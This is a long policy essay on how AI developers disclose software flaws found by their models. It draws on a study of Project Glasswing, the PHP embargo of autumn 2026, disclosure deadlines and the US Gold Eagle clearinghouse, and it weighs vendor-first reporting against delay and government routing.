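AI developers can report more flaws than makers can repair, and every flaw the makers announce also gives attackers information. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tested these worries in November 2026 by studying what happened to the companies in Project Glasswing.

Mosk used all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, with severity ratings from the US national database, and added 720 flaws that appeared only in China's. Mosk identified the flaws attackers had used from two catalogues of known attacks, CISA's and VulnCheck's. The study follows 13 companies with early access to Mythos Preview: the eleven outside launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese companies, from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. Anthropic's terms barred all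 of them from its models.

The two groups are very different in size. Before the launch a Glasswing firm disclosed about 29 flaws a month, and the average Chinese firm fewer than one. Mosk therefore compared their growth over the six months before and after the launch, with this equation:

log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × (Glasswing firm with access) + error

N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public in a month. The firm effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the month effect removes changes that affected everyone. β measures the extra growth at firms with the model. Mosk's estimate is 0.784, so disclosures rose to about 2.2 times the level they would otherwise have reached, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose slightly more, to about 2.5 times the level otherwise expected.

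Several checks support the direction of this result. Mosk tested a false launch date a year earlier and found no effect, and no single company accounts for the rise. Flaws found by the firms' own teams rose from about 4 to 32 per firm each month, so the firms were not just publishing other people's reports.

The size of the increase is less certain. The Chinese firms also lacked Claude Opus 4.6, which the Glasswing firms could use from February. When Mosk allows for this, the increase due to Mythos Preview falls to about 63%. Compared with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle and Intel, the increase is about 40%. That comparison covers only the first two months because it has to stop in May, before Anthropic widened access.

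Mosk found no sign that the extra flaws slowed repairs. One test used 658 flaws that the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys flaws from researchers, had reported to vendors. The Glasswing firms' repair times did not rise relative to other vendors', and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The other test measured how quickly Linux distributions, the packaged versions of Linux that people install, shipped fixes for flaws in the Glasswing firms' software. The median stayed at one day after publication. Even before they had the model, though, the Glasswing firms had fixed only 28% of the Zero Day Initiative's reports within 90 days.

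These tests also leave out flaws that nobody had yet fixed and announced. Anthropic counted more than 10,000 serious findings by its partners within about a month, while the estimate above implies roughly 470 extra disclosures a month across all 13 companies. Public records may therefore be missing a large backlog of known flaws.

Supporters of disclosure are most likely to quote the result on attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After it, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds, relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the drop was in flaws that attackers were already using when the vendor announced them.

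The number of exploited flaws stayed about the same, at roughly 6.5 a month across the Glasswing firms, while the total number of published flaws grew, so the fall in the percentage does not mean that attacks fell by two thirds. Mosk calls this dilution. Flaws that a model finds by reading code are usually ones that nobody is attacking, so adding many of them lowers the percentage even if attackers' behaviour doesn't change. Mosk describes the fall as "suggestive rather than established". It is statistically significant over one month but not three in the comparison with Chinese firms, and over three months but not one in the comparison with the 26 other firms.

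The steady number still supports the vendor-first view. The additional flaws looked as dangerous as earlier ones on a standard scoring system. The number of Glasswing firms' flaws with public, working exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to the 26 other firms, roughly in line with the growth in disclosures. Attackers therefore had more flaws to exploit but do not seem to have exploited more of them. However, the counts are small enough that they rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. Any benefit from finding flaws before attackers do might also take longer than six months to appear.

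Outside researchers who had specialized in the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. Some of the decline may have begun earlier. If the shift is real, companies without the model gained some of the attention that companies using it no longer needed.

Using Chinese firms as the main comparison creates problems that the equation cannot remove. Since 2021 Chinese law has required vendors to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days and has restricted what researchers may publish. If the authorities had tightened these rules after the Glasswing launch, Chinese disclosures would have fallen and the model's effect would look too large. Mosk found that Chinese vendors published more of their own flaws after the launch, about 62 a month compared with 46 before,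 but public databases would not show any flaws that the authorities kept out of all of them. Evidence of attacks also appears later for Chinese products. The first evidence typically appears 175 days after a flaw is published, compared with the same day for a Glasswing firm, and the main comparison contains only eight Chinese flaws that attackers used within three months.

Anthropic also chose the participants, which were some of the richest software companies in the world. Their ability to keep up is little evidence that a project with two volunteers could do the same. Mosk could not see whether users installed the patches, so the study measures what vendors did, not how safe people's machines became.

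The study is also limited as evidence about whom to tell first, because the Glasswing firms were often searching their own products, which made the finder and the maker the same company. The results suggest that makers with good security teams can use a large amount of new information without an obvious rise in attacks, but they do not show what would have happened if a government had received the same information two weeks earlier.

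### Rare cases and private exceptions

The main objection to a rigid rule is that following it will sometimes be a mistake. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in a controller for water pumps, and the controller's manufacturer has gone out of business. There is nobody to write a patch, and the utilities need to know about the flaw. This case is fairly easy to provide for in advance, because the rule can say that the developer goes to a coordinator if the maker no longer exists or does not answer.

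The vendor-first rule is harder to defend when the flaw is in a Chinese router. Under the two-day reporting law, a developer that tells the vendor should expect the Chinese government to know about the flaw almost at once, perhaps months before most owners have a patch. But if the developer stays silent, the router's owners, many of them outside China, will not get a patch at all, and criminals already use flaws in cheap Chinese routers to assemble large networks of hijacked devices. The rule probably still gives the better result for most such products, though its supporters should admit that the government's head start is a drawback.

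Others think the rule puts too much weight on the maker. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, who led cybersecurity policy reviews for two US presidents. She argues that disclosure must become a coordinated national and international effort that includes governments, infrastructure operators and emergency responders. If a flaw affects every hospital in a country, the maker alone cannot organize the response. But the hospitals would still need the maker's patch, and an AI developer can tell the maker and a government agency on the same day. Hathaway's argument is therefore mainly against telling only the maker.

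Project Zero's record suggests that a strict deadline rarely needs exceptions. By July 2025 Google had extended its deadline for publication in 10 of 2,103 cases, and the team publicly lists each one with the number of days allowed. The longest was 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors that many companies had to work around together. None of the ten exceptions involved keeping a flaw from the maker. An AI developer could likewise be flexible about publication dates while always telling the maker.

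Supporters of the rule also distrust exceptions that a company makes in private, because outsiders cannot tell a justified one from a favour to a customer or an agency. A published rule at least lets people notice when a company breaks it. In June VulnCheck compared Anthropic's public list with its policy. Ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication, and another 168 would reach it within 30 days. In November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious reports were overdue, gave the maintainers 30 more days and said it would then publish. Nobody could have checked OpenAI this way, because it does not commit to strict dates.

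But VulnCheck could examine only the findings that Anthropic had put on its list. If a developer neither records a flaw publicly nor reports it, outsiders will see no missed deadline. A rule of telling the maker every time is therefore hardest to check when a company has decided to withhold a flaw, which is the case that matters most. An auditor with access to a developer's internal records could compare the developer's confirmed findings with the reports it sent, but none of the three policies provides for such an auditor.

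## The case for delaying reports or technical details

A developer that always tells the software's maker first still has to decide when to do so and how long to wait before telling everyone else. It can delay its report to the vendor or maintainer because maintainers may be overloaded. It can wait until a patch is ready before telling the public that a flaw exists, because a patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. It can hold back the technical details an attacker would want for even longer, because some equipment takes years to update. These reasons are largely independent, so a developer could accept one and reject the others.

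### Reports that maintainers cannot absorb

In May 2026 Anthropic said that several open-source maintainers were severely short of time, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly because they needed longer to design patches. Even a report that can wait takes up time, because somebody has to open it to learn whether it is urgent. Daubois (2026) writes in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that only "a small group of volunteers and PHP Foundation contractors" handles the reports about PHP, and that nobody gives a verdict until a member of the team has read the report and tried to reproduce the fault. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) states that between July 1 and October 21 the team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated others or could not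 be reproduced. If a developer takes an extra week to check its findings and drops the bad ones, maintainers will probably welcome the delay.

Anthropic's public dashboard shows how far repairs have fallen behind. The May figures come from the copy that Coopersmith posted to a security mailing list, and the November figures come from the dashboard itself.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
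| Projects with at least one report | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knew | 97 | 629 |
| Flaws reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic sent about 150 reports a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the bugs already reported to them. This estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic doesn't hear of every fix, and it sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some of them describe bugs that don't exist. Still, maintainers had not yet answered about 1,450 of the reports.

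Publication is further behind than patching. In May, 88 of the 97 patched flaws had a CVE record or a GitHub advisory (a public notice on the website where many open-source projects keep their code). By November, Claude's findings had received 230 CVE numbers, but the dashboard listed only about 95 of them. The others belong to flaws that are still in their private period or whose records are not yet public.

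Confirmed findings also wait in a queue that maintainers cannot see. By November, the outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, and Anthropic had reported 1,862 through that route. That left up to about 4,100 waiting, although some are duplicates and others are bugs that no maintainer would bother to fix. Anthropic attributes the wait to limited capacity. Its policy is also to try to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large number of findings, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

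A delay that the maintainer has agreed to is much easier to defend than one that the finder imposes. A finder who holds back reports without telling the maintainer is setting the maintainer's priorities for them. If the maintainer knows that forty more reports are coming, they can ask for money or volunteers, or remove a risky feature that few people use.

Some projects can handle an increase in reports. When OpenAI found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, its system also wrote a patch for each, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* says the maintainers moved quickly to fix them. But large companies pay many of the people who work on Linux, and few other open-source projects have that kind of help.

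### Proving a date without revealing the flaw

A finder that keeps a flaw secret for months may later have to show that it knew about the flaw. Anthropic can do this with the hashes it publishes, a method called hash commitment. It runs the details of each finding through a public formula, SHA-3-512, which turns a text of any length into 512 bits, usually written as 128 letters and digits. Changing a single comma gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second text that gives the same one.

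If the text a finder publishes months later matches the string, the finder has not changed the text. This removes one motive for publishing early, because a finder no longer has to reveal a flaw to get credit for it.

Anthropic's list of commitments had 7,349 entries on November 2, about 2,260 more than the number of flaws it had reported. Some of the extra entries may be findings it has withdrawn, and the rest are findings it plans to report. Outsiders can see a hash and a date for those, so they can tell roughly how long Anthropic has held each one, but not what the flaw is or whose software it affects.

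The dates come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash or first put it online. A hash lets an outsider confirm only that the text existed by the time someone else could have saved a copy of the hash. Hashes also cannot show that the list is complete. In June VulnCheck noticed that the list left out a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, the only CVE Anthropic had named when it announced Project Glasswing. The dashboard now includes it.

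The same month, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic would not release details and just said "trust us". Hashes partly address this complaint because they let people check Anthropic's claims later. Until then, people have to take Anthropic's word that the secret findings are real and serious.

### Ten weeks of secrecy over PHP

Maintainers repair open-source code in public, where attackers can read the patch, which is a good reason to keep even the existence of a flaw quiet for a while. If the flaw becomes known before the patch is released, attackers know where to look and users can do very little. Ideally, users would hear about the flaw on the day they can protect themselves. The repair of PHP in autumn 2026 was the most ambitious attempt so far to achieve this timing for a flaw found with AI.

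PHP limits how much memory each request to a website can use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run programs on the server without logging in. By some estimates, PHP runs about 70% of websites.

The PHP Foundation, which pays some of the language's developers, admits that one of them saw the first signs of the problem in 2024. Nobody had a working attack at the time. The security team designed several repairs, but each could have broken existing programs, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team decided by consensus and could not agree on one. Work stopped and restarted for months, which the Foundation now calls "a structural failure".

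On August 11, 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack based on the same fault. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, although Calif was using OpenAI's model as part of OpenAI's own program. Wiz, which sent its report on August 24, is a clearer case of a second finder. OpenAI reported further methods of attack on September 18. So nobody delayed a report to the maintainers, and only the public had to wait.

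OpenAI describes itself as leading the coalition that responded. Its five-stage plan, which grew out of the case, is meant for flaws that affect many products at once. Zorz sets out the stages:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw and write a fix, then use strong AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that need a head start begin to prepare. A distributor might adapt the fix to an older version, and a security company might write filters that block attacks before they reach a website.
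3. Governments hear about the flaw. In the PHP case, CISA heard, as did two White House bodies (the Super Intelligence Force and the Office of the National Cyber Director) and some foreign partners.
4. Once the fix and the plan for publishing are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors, hosting companies and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the participants publish guidance and help operators to install it.

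When choosing who gets early access, maintainers are meant to consider how well an organization can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Some participants learn only which traces of an attack to look for in their logs, while others get a working exploit.

The group given early notice of the PHP flaws grew large. In *PHP2Shell*, Wiz's account of the case, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) thank Akamai, Amazon, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and several others for preparing protections for customers who could not install the patch immediately. Secrecy lasted about ten weeks, until the CVE numbers of the two flaws began to circulate online at about 15:00 UTC on October 20, two days before the planned release. A CVE number contains no technical information, but attackers can infer from it that something serious is about to appear.

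The PHP team released the patches early, at 13:40 UTC the next day, according to a statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026). A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared packages that people could install. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, 2026). The PHP Foundation says that Chainguard, which supplies hardened versions of open-source software, broke the embargo (Gooding, *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, 2026). OffSeq, an automated threat feed, reports that attempts to attack PHP began shortly before the patches were public. That would not be surprising, but the evidence is weak.

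The vulnerability stayed secret for two months, even though several finders discovered it independently, and leaked when the patch was nearly ready and many organizations knew. One case is weak evidence, but it suggests that the fourth stage, when the most people know, should be as short as the participants can make it. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to weigh the benefits of telling many organizations early against the risk of a leak.

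Ten weeks was also not quite enough to repair PHP. Wiz had written that the patch fixed the problem at its core and removed all its variants. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the PHP team patched seven more critical flaws on November 19, one of which was a gap in the October fix. Somebody had also published another flaw two days after the October release. It was in the code that tracks the progress of file uploads, according to *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026), and users waited almost four weeks for the update expected to fix it.

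### Technical details and slow updates

Browsers usually update themselves. In the interview *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), Dusch, who works on AI and security for the PHP Foundation, explained that a PHP fix takes longer to reach a server. Often a Linux distribution or a hosting company has to package it first. Medical devices and industrial controllers can take even longer to update, because the owner may have to test the update, wait for a planned shutdown and send a technician. Some of this equipment runs for years on old software.

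Even ordinary organizations are slow to fix flaws. In 2025 they fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as known to be used by attackers, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. These figures come from an industry report quoted in *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity*, by the technology company WWT, and they lend some support to holding back technical details. Anthropic used to publish full details 45 days after a patch, slightly longer than that median. From January it will wait only 30 days, which will leave many organizations exposed when the details appear. It may wait longer if the patch is unusually hard to install or the software is unusually widespread.

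But holding back details helps only while attackers cannot work them out for themselves. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream said his team had watched an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after the disclosure of a critical flaw. That is only one case, but Mosk's data on the Glasswing companies cover more. Attackers rarely used a flaw within a month of publication, but when they did, the first evidence of an attack usually appeared on the day of publication. So a few weeks more or less of secrecy will probably make no difference for most flaws, but attackers may work out the details of the few they want well before thirty days have passed.

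AI is likely to shorten that time. Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz used frontier models to adapt their PHP exploits to several web applications within hours. Attackers with similar models could start from the patch and do the same.

Wiz, one of the companies involved in the PHP case, published an account within half an hour of the patch that named the faulty parts of the code and described what an attacker could do with each. Defenders need this kind of information to write filters and to check whether somebody has already broken in, but it can also help people find more flaws. One of the parts Wiz named was the upload-progress code, where the next flaw became public two days later. The post may have helped someone find that flaw, although the patch could have pointed them to the same place.

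Delay therefore seems most useful for equipment that owners cannot update quickly and whose code few people study. It helps less with a popular open-source program, because the patch already reveals most of the details. A finder that delays publication can still send the details privately to people who write defences, as long as it keeps that group small.

### Anthropic's shorter deadlines

OpenAI kept the PHP flaws private for 71 days after the first reports. Less than a month after that period ended, Anthropic announced its shorter deadlines of 30 and 45 days. Anthropic no longer expects a flaw to stay private for 90 days, now that other models may find it too.

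Several provisions make the change less abrupt. Reports that Anthropic sends before January 1, 2027 keep their old deadlines. If Anthropic and a maintainer disagree about how severe a flaw is, Anthropic will generally accept the maintainer's view, which can extend a deadline from 30 days to 45. Anthropic can also adjust any deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex.

The PHP bug would have needed that last exception. A 30-day deadline counted from August 11 would have ended on September 10, or on September 24 with the standard 14-day extension. The patch wasn't ready until almost four weeks after that, even though people were working on it full time and eventually through weekends. Anthropic would probably have agreed to wait. A short deadline with generous exceptions can still be useful, because most bugs are much simpler than this one, but the outcome then depends on Anthropic's judgment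 in the cases that matter most.

Anthropic did not always publish flaws when its old 90-day deadline passed, either. The company had reported 1,596 flaws by May 22, so the deadline for all of them had passed by late August. By November it knew of 629 patches. Even if each of those patches fixed a flaw from the May group, 967 flaws in that group would still have had no known fix. Some were probably false alarms, but this is a large number to leave unresolved.

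The extra 30 days that Anthropic gave maintainers for overdue serious flaws will run out in mid-December at the earliest, and Anthropic has not said how many flaws the extension covers. Publishing a large group of unpatched flaws at once would give attackers a list, but another extension would give maintainers good reason to doubt the new deadlines.

### Whether short deadlines help users

The history of the PHP flaw can support either side. With no deadline, the team knew about the problem for about two years without settling on a repair, as supporters of deadlines would predict. But the team struggled because it had few people who understood that part of the code, no proof that an attack was possible and no good way to choose between imperfect repairs. The working exploit proved that an attack was possible, and the Foundation paid for several people to work on the problem full time. The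 Foundation thinks the work would have been impossible without that funding. A deadline might have made the team choose a repair sooner, but it would not have given the team more staff.

Deadlines have probably worked so well for Google's Project Zero because it often reports to large companies, which can move engineers from other projects when a date approaches. Two volunteers can only work longer hours or release a patch they have not tested properly. The October fix for PHP took ten weeks of intense work and still turned out to be incomplete, so a deadline of three or four weeks might well produce more incomplete fixes.

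AI can do part of the work. Anthropic includes a proposed patch where it can, and it offers maintainers free scans and eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude. This should help a lot with ordinary bugs, but much of the difficulty with PHP was deciding which existing programs the team was willing to break, and writing patches quickly does not resolve that.

Publishing a flaw before there is a patch helps users only if they can do something about it. A website's owner can switch off a feature, filter traffic or take the site down for a day. Somebody with a vulnerable router usually can't do much except replace it, and most people will never read the notice. For them, publishing the details when a vendor misses its deadline mainly increases the number of people who know how to attack their router.

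Short deadlines seem likely to help users when the software's maker has staff and updates reach people automatically. I doubt they would help much with small projects unless the finder also sends fewer reports at a time or pays for some of the repairs.

 

The new deadlines also don't limit the first kind of delay, because the 30 days begin only when Anthropic sends its report. A confirmed flaw could wait six months in Anthropic's queue before its maintainer gets a month to fix it. If another model could find the flaw within 90 days, the wait in the queue is as dangerous as a slow repair. Anthropic could limit how long a confirmed finding may go unreported, and exceed that limit only when the maintainer has asked for a slower pace. Outsiders could check much of its compliance using the list of hashes and dates it already publishes.

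## The case for sending findings to a government clearinghouse

After a maintainer fixes an open-source library, the organizations that use it still have to learn that they need the fix. Many commercial products contain open-source code that their makers do not list. A hospital may not know that its scheduling system includes the library, and the maintainer probably doesn't know either. In 2021 attackers used a flaw in Log4j, a free tool that programs use to record their activity. CISA, private companies and others then spent months finding and fixing the products that contained the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

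A clearinghouse is a central office that collects reports of flaws from many finders and passes them to people who can act on them. Supporters of Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws, hope it can do this routinely.

### What a government can add

Intelligence agencies know something about which systems foreign governments want to sabotage, and police know which industries criminal gangs are attacking. An agency with that knowledge can tell a water utility which of fifty patches to install first. If the utility cannot patch an old controller, the agency can suggest another way to protect it. When Cybersecurity Dive, a trade publication, asked experts about Gold Eagle in August, the experts gave the most support to this kind of warning.

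Small organizations have the most to gain from a clearinghouse. JPMorganChase has a large security team and early access to Anthropic's models, while a rural hospital has neither. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, argued in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing what AI finds could "level the playing field" for local governments and other small operators.

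A clearinghouse could also remove duplicate reports. In the PHP case, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz reported the same fault within two weeks, and PHP's small security team had to deal with each report. If developers told a central office what they were scanning, they could avoid paying to search the same code.

Officials also promise to help maintainers with repairs. In The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, a senior White House official described a team from industry and government that ranks flaws and helps fix them.

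Most of these benefits do not require a developer to tell the government before the software's maker. Warnings and engineering help would work about as well if both heard on the same day. Filtering is the exception, because a clearinghouse can spare a maintainer false alarms and duplicates only if it sees the reports first. This is probably the best reason to go to the government first, and it has some force even for Anthropic, which has sent maintainers more than 3,000 reports without an outside check. But Anthropic could get the same result by paying for more checks.

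### How the government set up Gold Eagle

President Trump ordered the clearinghouse on June 2, 2026, in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form it with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The secretary had to consult the national cyber director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy at the White House, and the heads of CISA and the NSA. The clearinghouse's job under the order is to coordinate scanning, find and validate flaws, rank repairs, and coordinate the distribution of patches.

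The White House (2026) announced the launch of Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. The Treasury manages it, with CISA and the Pentagon as partners. Officials told CyberScoop that Gold Eagle would also look for flaws itself, using Mythos and other closed models.

Gold Eagle cannot force anyone to fix flaws. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes it as mainly a way to coordinate. The order also does not require companies to report flaws.

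### The path of a report

Suppose an AI developer finds a flaw in the software of a hospital's infusion pumps and submits it. Public accounts differ on where the report would go. When Gold Eagle launched, Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could submit a flaw through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website run by the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). CERT/CC is a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated disclosure between finders and vendors since 1988. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, instead describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and forwards selected ones to VINCE.

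CISA's own description from August is closer to the law firm's. According to the summary in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), Gold Eagle sorts the reports and removes duplicates, and those that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE. These accounts don't cover what happens to a report that doesn't qualify. If the infusion pump report didn't qualify and the developer had told nobody else, the manufacturer might never hear of the flaw.

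CERT/CC's usual rules are not specific to Gold Eagle, but they give some idea of what to expect once a case is open. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC forwards a report to the vendor "as soon as practical" and normally publishes after 45 days, whether or not a patch exists. Before then, it may inform its sponsors, people who can help with a solution, and critical infrastructure sites it believes are at risk. The hospitals could therefore learn of the vulnerability before the public does.

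Anthropic's new deadline for serious flaws is 30 days and CERT/CC's is 45, so the two would have to agree on which one applies. Both can make exceptions, but a vendor that expected 45 days would have reason to complain if Anthropic published after 30.

In July officials told The Record that they were still building a system to send details to the affected organizations without leaks. It is not clear from public documents who will have access to that system, or whether a hospital will get the technical details or only advice.

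The reporting route may also have changed since August. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* carries a notice that CISA would open its own platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17 and require it for all reports to CISA after November 17. The notice does not mention Gold Eagle, so a developer cannot tell from it whether the clearinghouse's cases have moved too.

There seem to be no published results from Gold Eagle since August. Without figures on how many flaws it has received and how many it has helped to fix, outsiders cannot test the White House's claim of unprecedented speed and scale. The officials in charge have had other problems. In November a cyber incident hit the Treasury bureau that tracks financial crime, and the White House was reorganizing its cybersecurity staff after a change of leadership, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber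 incident* (2026).

### What developers have agreed to share

Anthropic has said it will take part in the clearinghouse. SC Media, citing the news site Nextgov, reports that the company also promised federal officials early access to its threat-intelligence reports. These describe what attackers are doing and how, so an official who reads one may learn how a criminal group uses AI but won't get a list of unpatched flaws in other people's software from it.

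Anthropic's promise to take part is vaguer. It could mean sending every confirmed finding or only those that affect infrastructure, either before or after telling the maintainer. Anthropic's disclosure policy does not settle this, because it does not mention governments.

The administration did not name the participating companies at the launch, but OpenAI has shown how it handles disclosure in practice. When it led the response to the PHP flaws, CISA and White House officials learned of them after the maintainers and before the public. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, so a developer can give the clearinghouse's staff useful warning and still tell the software's maker first.

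The order makes the program voluntary, but a developer may not feel free to refuse. The Record reports that in June the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relented some weeks later. A company that has been through this has a reason to cooperate with the same officials.

### Whether an agency may use what it receives

Neither the order nor the White House's launch statement specifies whether the NSA can use a developer's submission to break into foreign computers before the vendor has patched the flaw, and neither mentions the VEP. The stated aims are defensive. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, spoke of a "wartime footing" but described the work as patching. The order also does not say that NSA staff will see submissions. It only requires the Treasury to consult the agency's director when forming the clearinghouse.

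The order invites developers to give the government early access to their strongest models, subject to confidentiality protections and to "use, and nondisclosure requirements", but Section 2(d) has no similar wording for flaws. The order's closing provisions leave agencies' existing legal powers intact and give nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not rely on it to stop an agency from using a flaw.

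The Pentagon, which includes the NSA, also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute. K&L Gates explains that companies can trust such research centers with sensitive data because the centers must be objective and free of conflicts of interest. But the centers also owe their sponsor full disclosure of their affairs, which the firm warns could conflict with what submitters expect. Separately, CERT/CC's published policy allows it to share flaws with sponsors before publication and does not rule out the flaws reaching the NSA's hackers. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and CERT/CC would lose the trust of many researchers if it did.

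The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which encourages companies to exchange information about threats with each other and with the government, may provide some legal protection. Agencies can use what they receive under it only for certain purposes, mainly to protect against cyberattacks, respond to serious physical or economic threats, and investigate some crimes. Those purposes do not include gathering foreign intelligence. But the limits apply only to information that companies share in the way the law requires, and K&L Gates advises companies not to assume that a report sent through a university's platform qualifies.

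The same uncertainty affects the VEP, which covers only flaws the government knows about. If only Carnegie Mellon's staff have read a report, an agency could argue that the government does not know about the flaw. That argument is much weaker once CISA or Treasury officials have read the report.

The administration may have dealt with all this in agreements with participants or in classified guidance. In September, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* mentioned that contracts and government policies might contain such protections. In July, the NSA (2026) joined CISA and agencies from Japan and the Netherlands in publishing advice on setting up a disclosure program. This suggests that the NSA's defensive staff support coordinated disclosure, but the advice is for organizations that receive reports and is not a promise about the NSA's own operations.

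A short public rule could limit agencies to using submissions for defence and require the clearinghouse to tell the vendor within a few days. The limit on use would have to cover flaws that the vendor already knows about, because the VEP excludes them. Without such a rule, a developer can reduce the risk by telling the vendor no later than it tells Gold Eagle. An agency could still use the flaw, but the vendor would be working on a repair.

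### Doubts about capacity and leadership

Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, which secures AI-written code, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector is doing a great job and the government doesn't need to step in. He also pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the administration then cut the agency back. He would restaff it and rebuild its partnerships with infrastructure operators.

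He argues more persuasively for restoring CISA than for leaving the work to companies. Companies do not have the government's intelligence about foreign hackers, and they have little reason to call a small utility that is not a customer. CISA's part in Gold Eagle addresses part of his complaint, but a new clearinghouse cannot make up for the loss of experienced staff.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security, doubts that the Treasury should be in charge. Researchers and vendors have worked with CERT/CC for decades and also know CISA, while the Treasury lacks those relationships and has no experience coordinating repairs. The administration had some reason to choose the Treasury, since large banks were among the first users of Mythos. Treasury leadership might help Gold Eagle recruit banks, but its benefit to the volunteers who maintain a video library is less obvious.

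Moussouris also thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. Anthropic alone has been sending maintainers about 150 reports a week. Sending them to an understaffed clearinghouse first would only add a second queue to the one Anthropic already has. The Software Engineering Institute says automation and AI will analyze and rank reports before they reach CERT/CC's staff. That should help with duplicates, but people will still have to persuade reluctant vendors to act.

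In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris makes two further objections. The clearinghouse can prevent duplicate scanning only among its participants, and other researchers will keep scanning. It also cannot set one order for installing patches that is right for both a hospital and a bank, because at least two of the four criteria that CISA uses depend on the organization. This makes a central ranking less useful, but news that attackers have started to use a particular flaw is still urgent for anyone who runs the software.

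Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because organizations have learned to use models such as Mythos well. Filtering still has some value, since curl's maintainers rejected more than half of the published reports from Anthropic's automatic scanner, though Lorenc may be right about the most careful users. He sees Gold Eagle as a place to take a flaw that needs a national response, but he does not expect finders to go there first. He thinks the government has an important role in telling people what to do about such flaws.

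Lorenc's view seems the most practical of the three. Most AI-found flaws affect one project and need only a competent repair. Sending all of them to the government would use up analysts' time and, as Moussouris warns, create a single database worth stealing. A flaw in a controller that hundreds of utilities use is a better candidate for sharing. Moussouris thinks Gold Eagle could be valuable if the government runs it well. She advises it to take on only what it can handle, and to measure repair times before and after so people can tell whether it helped.

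### Industry-run clearinghouses

Industry groups had set up several similar programs before Gold Eagle launched. Moussouris distinguishes them by what they do, and Cybersecurity Dive names some of their backers.

| Program | Who runs it | Named supporters | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | Linux Foundation | Anthropic, Microsoft | Coordinates disclosure of flaws in open-source software |
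| Athena | Chainguard | Cisco, Cloudflare, JPMorganChase | Organizes findings about open-source software |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | None beyond its operators | Sells fixes |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury, with CISA and the Pentagon | Anthropic has said it will take part | Checks and ranks reports, and coordinates repairs and patches |

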